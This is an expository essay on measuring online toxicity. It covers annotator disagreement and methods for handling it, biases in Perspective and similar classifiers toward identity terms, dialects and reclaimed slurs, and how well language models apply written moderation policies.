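A low alpha shows that annotators disagreed, but not why. Replacing the annotators helps if they clicked at random, and rewriting the guideline helps if they interpreted it differently. Neither will help much if they understood the guideline and still disagreed about the comment.

Control questions with obvious answers can catch careless annotators. In the D3CODE study of 21 countries, Davani and colleagues included five plainly harmless comments and removed anyone who got one wrong. This catches many people who click at random, but not someone who answers "not offensive at all" every time. Bazaid and Zubiaga checked nine annotators, three each for Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, with 450 clear cases, half of them sexist. The annotators got 98.3% of these cases right on average, but the three annotators for a comment's dialect disagreed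 on 34% of the 6,731 comments in the final dataset.

Repeat labelling shows whether people's answers are stable. When Bazaid and Zubiaga's annotators labelled 96 comments from earlier batches a second time, they gave the same label 93.4% of the time. Someone who strays from their usual answer 3.4% of the time would contradict themselves on about 6.6% of comments, which matches this result. If all three annotators had shared the same usual answers, slips at that rate would have split them on at most about 10% of comments. Most of their disagreement therefore seems to come from stable differences between them, unless they remembered their earlier labels.

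Annotators can misread a guideline as consistently as they hold an opinion, so the best way to test whether the guideline is causing disagreement is to change it. Hakimi and colleagues first asked annotators a single broad question, and agreement was very low (Fleiss' kappa of 0.175). They then asked whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and, separately, whether it portrayed them negatively. In the next pilot, alpha was 0.49. Kappa and alpha are not identical measures, but the improvement suggests that the original question caused much of the disagreement. Annotators still agreed less about whether a comment was hostile than about whether it concerned immigration.

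HateXplain's annotators highlighted the words that led them to label a post "hate", "offensive" or "normal". *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) found that 43% of the disputed posts in the test set were split only between "hate" and "offensive". It also compared pairs of annotators who had given one of these posts different labels. In 58% of the pairs, more than half of the words highlighted by either annotator were highlighted by both. These annotators had mostly noticed the same words but disagreed about where offence becomes hatred. That could be a real dispute, or the guideline may not have defined the boundary.

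Patterns across many labels can also help distinguish real disagreement from careless labelling. In the American study by Sap and colleagues, people with racist beliefs rated racist posts as less offensive, which random clicking would not produce. One of Bazaid and Zubiaga's three Moroccan annotators called 33% of comments sexist, and another called 55% sexist. All three had done well on the control questions, so they probably differed in how strict they were.

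### The most that one label can achieve

If a share *p* of annotators call a comment toxic, the label "toxic" matches their judgement and "not toxic" matches that of the remaining 1 − *p*. A single label can therefore match at most max(*p*, 1 − *p*) of the annotators. When 60% call a comment toxic, even a perfect classifier contradicts the other 40% of annotators.

The limit for a whole test set is the average of the limits for its comments. If annotators split 95% to 5% on 80% of the comments and 60% to 40% on the rest, no classifier that gives one label per comment can match more than 88% of their judgements. A site can match more judgements if it gives different readers different labels. For example, if 30% of community A and 80% of community B judge a comment "not toxic", and the communities are the same size, giving everyone that label matches 55% of judgements. Labelling the comment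 "toxic" for A and "not toxic" for B matches 75%.

Small groups of annotators make this limit look too high. If the public is evenly divided, no label can match more than 50% of it, but the larger side of a three-person panel always has at least two votes, and its average share is 75%. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) reduces this problem by splitting each item's annotators into two groups, using one group's labels to estimate the limit and the other's to score the classifier. Under this method, a score clearly above the limit counts as a sign of an error, such as leaked test labels, and not of superhuman performance.

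### Removing slips but keeping disagreement

Some disagreement with a classifier comes from annotators' own slips, and it would be unfair to count these against it. In 2021, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues proposed a correction that they called the "disagreement deconvolution". It scores a classifier against each annotator's *primary label*, the answer that the person would give most often if they labelled the same comment many times. For toxicity, they used 1.8 million comments from a Jigsaw dataset, with 4 to 10 annotators each. The method has four steps:

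1. *Estimate how often people stray from their primary label.* Jigsaw's data contains about 100,000 repeat labels. If people stray with probability *f*, their two answers differ with probability *r* = 2*f*(1 − *f*). For comments that 55–60% of annotators called toxic, *r* was 0.291, which makes *f* 0.176.
2. *Correct the share of "toxic" labels.* If the observed share is *s*, the share of people whose primary label is "toxic" is (*s* − *f*)/(1 − 2*f*). For a comment that 6 of 10 annotators called toxic, this gives (0.6 − 0.176)/(1 − 0.352), or 65%. (The paper's own worked example gives 54% toxic, 28% non-toxic and 18% discarded, which is nearly the same ratio.)
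3. *Draw new labels.* For each comment, draw 10 labels at random using the corrected shares.
4. *Score the classifier* against all 10 labels instead of one majority label.

A hypothetical classifier that always gave the majority label had an AUC of 1.0 on the usual test, but 0.734 after the correction. A real model's AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.726. The hypothetical classifier found only 49% of the individual "toxic" judgements, so about half of these judgements were of comments that most annotators did not find toxic. By contrast, when the researchers tested the method on choosing the right sense of an ambiguous word, perfect majority labels still matched 99.7% of primary labels.

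A model that ranked comments by the share of people who object to them could score above 0.734, because AUC measures how well scores rank comments and the imaginary classifier only answers yes or no. The correction removes only some of the noise. For 577 comments, at least one person had labelled the comment three or more times, so Gordon and colleagues could check their estimates against people's most frequent answers. The correction moved the measured accuracy 27% of the way towards the value based on those answers, and the AUC 36% of the way.

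Later studies have used a simpler test, comparing a model's errors on disputed and undisputed comments. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's Arabic data, a general-purpose language model and two smaller trained models misclassified 30–45% of disputed comments and 9–23% of unanimous ones. Muhumuza and colleagues trained a model on HateXplain's majority labels, and its accuracy fell from 80% on unanimous posts to 58% on disputed ones. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because luck partly decides which side wins a two-to-one vote. But the model was also overconfident. When it misclassified a post that annotators had split between "hate" and "offensive", its average confidence was 71%.

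### What each method assumes about truth

*Majority vote* works best when there is a correct answer and annotators make independent mistakes. If each of three annotators is right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. Hakimi and colleagues found some support for using majority vote on their TikTok comments. A domain expert agreed with the majority on 88% of 120 comments. The expert also agreed with individual annotators (average kappa 0.65) more than the annotators agreed with one another (0.47). This could be because the annotators were making imperfect attempts at an answer that the expert knew, or because the expert merely had a typical opinion.

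Voting does not correct mistakes that most annotators share, such as missing the point of the racist joke about Harlem.

*Training on the distribution of labels*, also called soft-label training, does not require a correct answer. If two of three annotators call a comment toxic, the developer trains the model to output 0.67 instead of 1. The model is meant to predict how opinion divides in a particular pool of annotators, so the make-up of the pool still matters. For the comment in the opening example, the model should output 0.30 or 0.60 depending on which community supplied most of the annotators. A reader could not tell from either number that A and B disagree. The developer also needs many annotators for each comment to estimate accurately what share of the pool would call it toxic, because three annotators can only produce 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1.

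*Predicting each annotator's label* keeps information about who objected. It assumes that people have fairly consistent views that a model can learn. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani and colleagues trained a model with shared layers, which learn from everyone's labels, and a separate final layer for each annotator. They tested it on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, labelled for hate speech by 18 people. The majority vote of its predictions matched the real majority label with an F1 of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. Training took 22 minutes, compared with 21 for the majority-label model and 158 for a separate model for each annotator.

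Results for emotions were less clear. The new model did better on only two of six emotions in Reddit comments, or on four when the researchers dropped annotators with few labels. But the spread of its predicted votes nearly always matched human disagreement better than ordinary confidence estimates did. On Gab, the predicted votes were much more divided when the final answer was wrong. Davani and colleagues suggest that a site could send posts with divided votes to a human moderator.

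*Choosing a jury* assumes that a dispute may have no neutral answer, so somebody should decide openly whose views count. In *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), a site owner decides how many seats each group gets. The program then repeatedly draws annotators from those groups, predicts how each would judge a new comment, and combines the predictions. In the paper's opening example, the expected vote for "toxic" is 49% when group A has seven seats and group B has five. Giving A one more seat raises the vote to 53% and reverses the verdict. The program can search for the smallest change in seats that would reverse a verdict, which shows the owner how much the verdict depends on who is on the jury.

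Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for toxic comments. The proportion of non-white members in their juries was 2.9 times that in the annotator pool behind a large toxicity dataset, and the proportion of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. A jury can also vary with the subject, for example by including more religious people when a comment is about religion. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) automate a similar choice with a model that predicts which group a text targets and how members of that group would rate it, even if they are a small part of the annotator pool.

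However, the jury members have not read the new comment. The method predicts their judgements, and these predictions may be poor for groups with few annotators in the original data. Orlikowski and colleagues also found that group averages are a poor guide to individuals, but jury learning avoids part of this problem by modelling individuals instead of groups.

*The Rasch model*, which comes from educational testing, assumes that everyone is judging the same underlying quality but that some people are stricter than others. The Measuring Hate Speech project uses a version of it, set out in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020). For yes-or-no questions, a simple form is:

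log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *h* − *d* − *t*

*P* is the probability that an annotator answers yes to a question about a comment. The comment's hatefulness is *h*, the annotator's tolerance is *t*, and *d* is higher for questions that annotators answer yes to only in severe cases. For example, if *h* is 2 and *d* is 1, an annotator with a tolerance of 1 says yes 50% of the time, while an annotator with a tolerance of −1 says yes 88% of the time. The model estimates *h*, *t* and *d* together, which places comments, annotators and questions on one scale. A comment's score then depends much less on whether strict or tolerant annotators labelled it.

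The assumption of a single quality can be tested. Suppose each community in the opening example consists of people with the same tolerance. The answers of 70% and 20% would then make B about 2.2 units more tolerant than A, whatever the comment. If half of A called another comment toxic, about 10% of B should do the same. If half of B did too, the two communities would differ in more than strictness, and one scale could not represent both. The Indian and American ratings of ableist comments differ in this way, since each group was stricter than the other about some comments. In the D3CODE paper, Davani and colleagues criticise the item-response approach for merging annotators' different views into a single construct. The Rasch scale also has equal units, and it is doubtful that an umbrella concept can be measured in them.

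### Results from 2025 and 2026

The Learning With Disagreements competition compares many of these methods on shared data. Its 2025 edition used four datasets on sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and logical inference (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*). None covered toxicity, although an earlier edition had included hate speech. Fifteen teams tried to predict the distribution of annotators' answers, each annotator's individual answers, or both.

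The overall winner in both tasks was a language model that received as many of an annotator's earlier labels as possible before predicting the next one. The earlier labels greatly improved its results, while demographic information made almost no difference. Another team's smaller trained model did benefit from information about annotators' nationality and ethnicity. The three best systems all predicted individual answers first and derived the distribution from them.

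Even the winning system had difficulty predicting individual annotators' labels. On irony, it got 28.9% of them wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label. It did better at predicting how labels were distributed. Its estimate of the share of "ironic" labels was off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the simple guess. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show whether the systems could predict new people's answers.

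Bazaid and Zubiaga compared majority labels, soft labels and individual predictions on the same Arabic comments. Their trained models predicted the majority label almost equally well under all three methods, with average F1 scores of 0.751 to 0.755. The error in the predicted share of "sexist" votes fell slightly, from 25 percentage points with majority labels to 24 with soft labels and 23.5 with individual predictions. Soft labels usually brought predictions closer to the annotators on disputed comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones.

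None of the models reliably identified the disputed comments. The best AUC was 0.67, compared with about 0.6 for a simple model based on word counts. This weakens the case for sending a post to a moderator whenever the predicted votes are divided. Davani and colleagues' better results on Gab may partly reflect easier data, since their model's uncertainty was almost always low for posts it correctly classified as harmless. By contrast, Bazaid and Zubiaga had deliberately included more comments that another model had flagged as sexist.

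On HateXplain, Muhumuza and colleagues found no significant benefit from soft labels on disputed posts. A model with separate predictions for 106 annotators was slightly less accurate on those posts than one using majority labels (54.5% compared with 57.9%), but it was much less confident in its mistakes. They averaged its predictions across all annotators, so minority views could disappear again at the last step. They did not try a jury because HateXplain does not record who its annotators are.

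Grouping annotators by how they label may work better than modelling each one separately. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and trains a model to predict each group's labels. On several datasets, this worked better than using majority labels or predicting each person's labels, presumably because a group supplies more examples than one person.

So far, the new methods seem better at describing disagreement than at improving a yes-or-no answer. This is fairly unsurprising, because the usual test still counts the majority label as correct. Even a model that had learned a minority's view perfectly would be marked wrong whenever that view differed from the majority label.

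### A moderator still has to decide

One objection to keeping the disagreement is that a site must still either delete a comment or leave it up. If 45% of readers object, somebody has to decide whether that is enough to delete the comment. Gordon and colleagues make the same point in *Jury Learning*. They accept that no classifier can satisfy everyone, and add that a percentage alone does not show who disagrees or why.

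Keeping individual judgements until the end lets people see and change this choice, though someone still has to make it. If communities A and B are the same size, a site that counts every reader equally finds that 45% consider the comment toxic, and keeps it. A site that removes anything a majority of either community finds toxic would delete it, because 70% of A object. A third option is to hide the comment in A's forum and show it in B's. All three rules use the same labels, so a site can switch between them without collecting new ones. If it had stored only "not toxic", neither its staff nor its users could tell that most of A objected.

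The choice of jury can be visible and still be unfair. A site owner who wants to keep a popular but abusive user could try several juries and choose the most lenient. This would be harder if the owner published the jury's composition and voting rule in advance. Users could then argue about who should be on the jury, though A and B might disagree about that too.

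## What trained classifiers pick up instead of the concept

After a developer decides whose judgements count, the model still has to learn them from labelled examples. The training program keeps any adjustment that helps to predict the labels, so a word or style that appears mostly in abusive comments will raise the score even if it has nothing to do with abuse. Computer scientists call this shortcut learning, and it is one source of what Messick called construct-irrelevant variance.

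### How "gay" became a sign of toxicity

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) documents an early case from Jigsaw's own work. Early versions of a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles, gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but only 0.5% of all training comments. In the paper's test sample, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the same share of training comments was toxic, then about 370 of the roughly 640 that contained "gay" were toxic. That is 58%, or six times the overall rate. The same rough calculation gives 19% for "muslim" and 6% for "heterosexual".

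Suppose a simple model gives each word a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability that the comment is toxic. A comment with no informative words scores 0.096, the overall share of toxic comments. To fit the comments that contain "gay", training raises that word's weight until they score about 0.58 on average. Words like "I", "am" and "man" occur in all sorts of comments, so their weights stay near zero, and "I am a gay man" also scores about 0.58. In practice, insults in the same comments would account for part of the pattern, so "gay" would get a smaller weight. The model can learn this association even if the annotators labelled every comment correctly, because 58% is a reasonable estimate for someone who knows only that a comment from this collection contains "gay".

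Dixon and colleagues used a neural network that can take neighbouring words into account, so it could in principle have learned when "gay" is harmless, but its training data contained too few harmless uses. Toxic comments also tended to be short, which probably made the network more likely to rate a five-word sentence as toxic.

The researchers tried to fix the model by adding harmless text to its training data. For the identity terms with the worst imbalance, they added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, enough to make each term's share of toxic examples match the overall share at each comment length. They assumed that encyclopaedia articles were rarely toxic, and a check of 1,000 examples found 99.5% non-toxic. For comparison, they trained another model with 4,620 random passages added.

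They tested the models on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting identity terms into templates such as "I hate all ___". The repair raised the AUC on these sentences from 0.952 to 0.960 and hardly changed it on ordinary comments. They also measured the gap between each term's false positive rate (the share of harmless sentences flagged) and the overall rate. The repair reduced the sum of these gaps from 74.1 to 52.9 (29%), while the random passages raised it slightly. One run with 51 terms could not produce a sum above 51, so the totals presumably cover all ten training runs. If so, the average gap fell from about 14.5 percentage points to 10.4.

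Most of the unevenness therefore remained. The method also depends on someone thinking of the right words. Because the added passages came from an encyclopaedia rather than conversation, a model could learn that "gay" is harmless there and still treat it as a sign of toxicity in a comment.

Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this sort of bias. Dixon and colleagues imagine a model that gives higher scores to all comments containing "short", toxic or not. Among these comments, the toxic ones still mostly outscore the others, with an AUC of 0.93. The AUC is also 0.93 for the "tall" and "average" comments when each set is tested separately. It falls to 0.79 when all three sets are combined, because harmless "short" comments outscore many toxic comments from the other sets.

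*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced measures that compare the spread of scores across groups, along with a large test set of real comments in which crowdworkers had marked references to identities. Jigsaw then ran a public competition on unintended bias, a step Hartmann and colleagues call rare for a commercial provider.

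### Swearing as a shortcut

Swear words are a harder case because they are often part of what makes a comment rude, but a model can rely on them too much. *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) cites earlier research in which adding one swear word to "You are great" raised its score on an older version of Perspective from 0.03 to 0.82.

Piedras and colleagues tested a newer version of Perspective with SASS, a set of 250 sentences in ten categories. Eight categories contain remarks that the researchers considered toxic and expected Perspective to miss, such as blackmail, sarcasm and sexual harassment. Another contains harmless sentences meant to trigger false alarms, and the last contains neutral ones. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective flagged 34 sentences, including only about 9 of the 181 that the researchers had rated toxic, for an F1 of 0.08. "You look so good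 in that dress, and probably even better with it off" scored 0.23, while a sentence calling a surfer's feat "freaking crazy" scored 0.67. Perspective also flagged all 18 of the false-alarm sentences that contained swear words.

These figures don't show how often Perspective fails in ordinary use. The researchers wrote 15 of the 25 sentences in each toxic category by trying ideas on Perspective and keeping those that scored below 0.5. They used what they had learned to write the other ten, and they supplied the "human" ratings themselves. On 1,000 tweets from a standard hate speech test, Perspective's F1 was 0.48.

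SASS is more useful as a collection of possible failures, though some of its entries are disputable. It classes "It's weird how she's taller than her husband" as misogyny and "You shouldn't think that way" as gaslighting. Many people would call the first remark merely tactless and would need much more context to call the second manipulative. A low score for the remark about the dress is a much clearer mistake.

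### African American English

The labels could all be correct in the case of identity terms, but annotators may have misread text written in dialect. African American English is a dialect that many black Americans and some other people speak. In December 2018, Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 0.06 and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 0.95, although the two sentences mean the same in this dialect and its speakers don't consider the second one toxic. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) investigated how widespread such differences were.

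Researchers used a program that estimates a tweet's dialect from its words. In a collection of about 25,000 tweets by Davidson and colleagues, tweets that looked like African American English were more likely to be labeled "offensive" (a correlation of 0.42). In about 100,000 tweets collected by Founta and colleagues, the correlation with the label "abusive" was 0.36.

Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. The first wrongly classified 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The second wrongly classified 26.0% of the harmless tweets in African American English as abusive, compared with 4.5% of those in white-aligned English. Annotators had labeled all of these tweets harmless, so the models exaggerated whatever bias the labels contained.

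Yet the first classifier was more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%). This can happen when nearly all the tweets in a group have the same label. Suppose 950 of 1,000 tweets are labelled offensive and 50 are not. A classifier that misses 34 of the offensive tweets and wrongly flags 23 of the 50 others is still 94.3% accurate. Davidson's team started its search from a list of hate speech terms, which probably brought in many tweets that used such words casually and few ordinary tweets in the same dialect.

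The researchers also ran the first classifier on 5.4 million tweets from people who had reported their race. On average, it gave tweets by black authors a 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for white authors. Reading this gap as bias assumes that the two groups' tweets are equally toxic on average. Sap and colleagues state this assumption and say that checking it would require a deep understanding of social norms about swearing. If one group swears more, whether part of the gap is an error depends on whether the definition of offensive covers all swearing or only attacks.

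Perspective's scores correlated with African American English at 0.31 and 0.45 in the two labelled collections, but at only 0.06 in a random sample of tweets. The last figure is low partly because the dialect is less common in a random sample. Still, the bias in everyday use was probably smaller than the most striking sentence pairs suggest.

All these results apply to an older model, since Jigsaw had introduced a new one by 2022. But Hartmann and colleagues still list African American English among the kinds of language that Perspective disproportionately flags. They add that outsiders cannot tell whether the cause is the annotators, their instructions or the choice of texts, because Jigsaw has not documented these well enough.

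Sap and colleagues also tested whether annotators would change their judgements if they were told a tweet's estimated dialect or its author's likely race. Five workers in each condition rated each of 1,351 tweets. Without extra information, workers judged that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings. This fell to 33.1% when they saw the dialect and to 30.1% when they saw the race. Workers found these tweets personally offensive in 26.9% of ratings without extra information and 18.0% when they saw the race. The drop was smaller when they saw the dialect, and it was not significant.

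Missing knowledge seems to explain some of the original ratings. But workers were also told in the instructions that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, so some may have just followed that hint. Others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

### Drag queens' tweets

*Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) used Perspective to score tweets by prominent American drag queens. Perspective rated a significant number of their accounts more toxic than white nationalists' accounts. The researchers then read the tweets and found that Perspective had scored some as toxic because of words that are usually offensive but had other meanings in LGBTQ speech. For example, one drag queen wrote of another, "So proud of this bitch. Love seeing you on @AmericanIdol."

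A white nationalist may post many harmless tweets alongside a few vicious ones, so a lower average for the account doesn't mean that Perspective scored the vicious tweets low. But the researchers also compared individual tweets, and found racist ones by white supremacists that Perspective had rated low in toxicity. Together, the results fit a tool that reacts strongly to rude words and weakly to contempt expressed politely. Like the 2018 results on dialect, they come from an older version of Perspective.

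Linguists call this kind of joking mock impoliteness. *Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance* (Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues, 2022) argues that among drag queens it strengthens friendships and helps people build a thick skin against real abuse. On Twitter, however, strangers see jokes meant for friends. An annotator who doesn't know the custom may reasonably expect the exchange to make people leave the conversation, and so label it toxic under Perspective's definition.

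Díaz and colleagues do not think the speakers' consent is enough to make such language acceptable. Two homophobic people may happily exchange slurs about gay men. A newcomer to drag may mistake a joke for malice, and some members of the community don't enjoy this humour. So knowing that both people in a conversation are gay would help a moderator, but would not settle every case.

### Differences between languages

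A tool can be too harsh in one language and too lenient in another. Hartmann and colleagues cite two studies of Perspective. Nogara and colleagues (2025) found that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Ghosh and colleagues (2021) found that it scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97.

A difference in scores may come from poor coverage of a language or from a real difference in what its speakers find rude. To tell these apart, a developer needs speakers of each language to rate the same messages in their own language. If Hindi speakers find a word as abusive as English speakers find its translation, but the model gives only the English word a high score, then the gap comes from poor coverage of Hindi. Poor coverage probably explains the gap between 0.10 and 0.97. Average ratings in D3CODE differed only modestly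 between regions, so a difference in norms this large seems implausible, though its participants rated only English comments.

The German result is harder to interpret. The gap also appeared when Nogara and colleagues compared texts with their translations, so it cannot come only from Germans writing nastier messages. If German readers judge the German versions no more harshly than English readers judge the English ones, the German scores are too high. Suppose three messages score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in English, and 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75 in German. A threshold of 0.5 flags one English message and two German ones, although the messages rank in the same order in both languages. A separate threshold of 0.65 for German would correct this, but a separate threshold for Hindi would not help with the Hindi word, because one low enough to catch a score of 0.10 would also flag many harmless comments.

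If German readers really were stricter, higher scores would be right for a forum of German readers but wrong for comparing German and English politicians by a common standard. Some differences of this kind are built into the language, such as the Hindi distinction between *tū* and *āp*, the informal and polite words for "you". Better Hindi training data would teach a model this difference rather than remove it.

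### What a single text leaves out

Perspective scores each text without information about the conversation, the author or the target. Hartmann and colleagues report that it also scores only the first 501 characters, a limit that its published documentation omits. If someone quoted an abusive message longer than that and then condemned it, Perspective would score only the abuse.

Quotation and counterspeech (replies that oppose hateful remarks) repeat hateful words. "A man on the bus told me that people like me are vermin" reports an insult, and "Anyone who calls refugees vermin should be ashamed" condemns one. A good reader can tell this from the sentences alone, so a better model could learn to do so too. But the reply "So they're vermin, are they?" might mock the previous speaker or agree with him, and readers need the previous comment to know which.

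Even the whole conversation may not be enough to recognize reclaimed slurs and jokes between friends. The same greeting can be friendly from one gay man to another and threatening from a stranger who has followed the recipient across three websites. If 70% of the people who send a particular phrase mean it kindly and 30% mean it as abuse, a model that sees only the phrase will misclassify at least 30% of those messages. Information about the people involved could lower this minimum error rate, but more training data could not. Hartmann and colleagues want future tools to accept such information, though they warn that this would mean holding more personal data about people who are often poorly placed to bear the risk.

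Studies have found very different effects from showing annotators the conversation around a comment. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2020) had people label comments from Wikipedia talk pages with or without the previous comment and the discussion title. In one experiment, the context changed about 5% of the labels, some to toxic and some to non-toxic. Classifiers given the context did not perform noticeably better.

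A later study, *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (Yu et al., 2022), found a much larger effect. Annotators sorted Reddit comments into hate, counterspeech and neutral, and most of their judgements changed depending on whether they saw the previous comment.

The choice of comments and labels probably explains much of the difference. Most remarks on a Wikipedia talk page concern sources, wording and formatting, and are harmless whatever came before them. Suppose context reverses the label of 40% of ambiguous comments but only 1% of clear ones. Context would then change about 5% of the labels in a sample where 10% of comments are ambiguous, and about 32% where 80% are. The labels Yu and colleagues asked for also depend more on context, because people often need to know what a reply is answering to tell hate from counterspeech.

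This also suggests why context did little for the classifiers of Pavlopoulos and colleagues. If only one label in twenty depends on the previous comment, the training data contain few examples from which a model can learn to use it, much as the Wikipedia model's data contained few harmless uses of "gay". A site with mostly routine comments may gain little on average from using context, but decisions about the comments that do depend on it are often the ones people appeal.

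### Mistakes or one group's norm?

Some critics think these failures have causes beyond faulty training. In *It ain't all good*, a dissertation on abuse detection, Khan (2021) describes content moderation as a filter meant to keep an environment sanitised. Khan argues that automated moderation is built around some people's experiences at the expense of others, who are often already marginalised. On this view, even a perfectly accurate classifier could be unfair, because it would apply one group's idea of clean speech.

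A score can be called a mistake by a shared standard if people who disagree about toxicity would still agree that the score is wrong. Jigsaw and its critics agree that "I am a gay man" should not score as toxic. They would presumably also agree that a word Hindi speakers find vicious should not get a low score. A high score for a plain report of abuse is usually a mistake too, although a forum may reasonably ban certain slurs even in quotation. Better data, separate thresholds or a larger model can reduce such errors without changing anyone's idea of toxicity.

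The results on African American English contain both kinds of problem. A classifier that flags tweets its own annotators considered harmless is wrong by their standard. An annotator who reads "his ass" as an insult because they don't know the dialect is also making a mistake, which an explanation can correct. But some people will understand the phrase and still think it too crude for public discussion. If their view determines the label, the model has learned a norm about respectable speech, and speakers of the dialect have good reason to ask why that norm should apply to them.

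The drag queens' jokes raise a similar distinction between misreading and real disagreement. Scoring a compliment between friends as an attack misreads it. But gay people themselves disagree about whether the friends should use a slur where other gay people will see it. People can also fully understand the SASS sentence about the tall wife and still disagree over whether it is sexist or merely awkward.

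Khan's criticism is therefore strongest for dialect, reclaimed slurs and manners. It is weaker for identity terms and missing vocabulary, because there the tool fails by its makers' own standard. But even errors that everyone agrees are errors can reflect whose experience the developers had in mind. Dixon and colleagues could correct errors only for the 51 terms on their list. A group whose name nobody thought to include would have had to notice the problem itself and persuade Jigsaw to fix it.

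## Whether language models given a written policy measure better

A site that wanted Perspective to be more lenient about friendly swearing depended on Jigsaw to collect new labels and train a new model. With a language model, the site can instead write a policy, such as "Label a comment hateful if it calls for denying people rights because of their religion," and put it in the prompt with each comment. The model returns a label and often a reason. A language model that classifies or scores text this way is called an LLM judge.

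An ordinary classifier learns the definition of a concept such as toxicity only from training labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a model that instead reads the definition in a written policy each time it classifies something.

Guard models such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma came in between. They are language models further trained to detect a fixed list of harms, mainly in conversations with chatbots. Later products let operators adjust the list. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lets a site choose categories such as "violent" or "sexual" and set a threshold for each request, whereas Qwen3Guard, an older guard model, has a fixed policy. But when a site only picks categories from a list, whoever trained the model still decides what they mean.

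Several guard models from 2026 take the operator's own rules as input, including Shieldstral, which builds on a Mistral model, and the one in *SingGuard* (2026). The model in *AdaGuard* (2026) judges the behaviour of AI agents and gives rule labels no fixed meaning, so "rule 3" can be about threats for one operator and privacy for another. Its 4-billion-parameter version was right in 89% of cases on one benchmark and 72% on another, so a model that accepts any policy may still apply some much better than others.

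### The case for a written policy

A written policy lets people see and change the definition. If a moderator notices that the model has allowed the comment about Muslims who "shouldn't be allowed to vote here", she can check whether the policy covers calls to remove people's rights, and add a sentence if it doesn't. If the policy already covers them, the model has made a mistake. With a trained classifier, she could not easily tell a gap in the definition from a model error, and fixing either would probably require new labels.

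Each site can also use its own definition. A gay forum can allow friendly uses of a slur that a school forum bans, and neither has to adopt the New York Times's idea of a good comment. Sites can run the model themselves, since the larger version fits on a single high-end graphics processor, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* model card.

However, a model given a written policy still relies on its training to interpret words such as "rude" or "hostile". OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which it modelled gpt-oss-safeguard, by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements. Even when a forum writes its own policy, people outside the forum therefore influence how the model applies it.

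If a site supplies no definition, the model depends even more on what it learned in training. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) lists a definition from Google's Gemini, which describes hate speech as attacking people for "things they can't control" and gives religion as an example. Many people change their religion, so a model that took this definition literally might treat attacks on converts differently from attacks on other believers.

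OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. Having a model read a policy for every post is also slow and expensive, so OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose which content needs a closer look. Even so, in some recent launches it used up to 16% of its computing power on safety reasoning.

### How well models apply a supplied policy

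The best evidence for giving models a written policy comes from Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* They labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky according to its policy, then gave the policy to several general-purpose models. On 1,000 random posts, Gemini 3.5 caught 67% of the violations, and 55% of its flags were correct. Bluesky's own mixture of software and human moderators raised no false alarms but caught only 12% of the violations. The F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.60 for Gemini and 0.22 for Bluesky. Only 2.7% of the random posts broke the rules, so these figures rest on fewer than 30 violations.

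Adding specific rules and exceptions to each label's short description roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%.

The specialised guard models did worse than the general models they were built from. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, while its parent model scored 0.44. Shieldstral's makers designed it to follow different policies, but it flagged 34% of the random posts and scored 0.13, compared with 0.35 for its parent. A "safety" model is therefore not necessarily the better choice for a site that wants to enforce its own rules.

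Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, tested more directly whether a definition helps. They had seven models classify texts from four hate speech datasets, with and without each dataset's own definition and descriptions of its labels. Adding these significantly increased agreement with the dataset's labels in 8 of the 28 comparisons and significantly reduced it in 8, while the other 12 were inconclusive. CoPE, a model trained to apply supplied policies, agreed less with the labels on three of the four datasets when given this material.

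The definitions did affect the models' answers. One small Qwen model's answers changed on 21% of the texts in a dataset, with 7% of the texts going from wrong to right and 14% from right to wrong. Splitting a definition into separate questions, as in the checklist approach, was no more reliable, with 6 significant gains and 11 losses in 30 comparisons.

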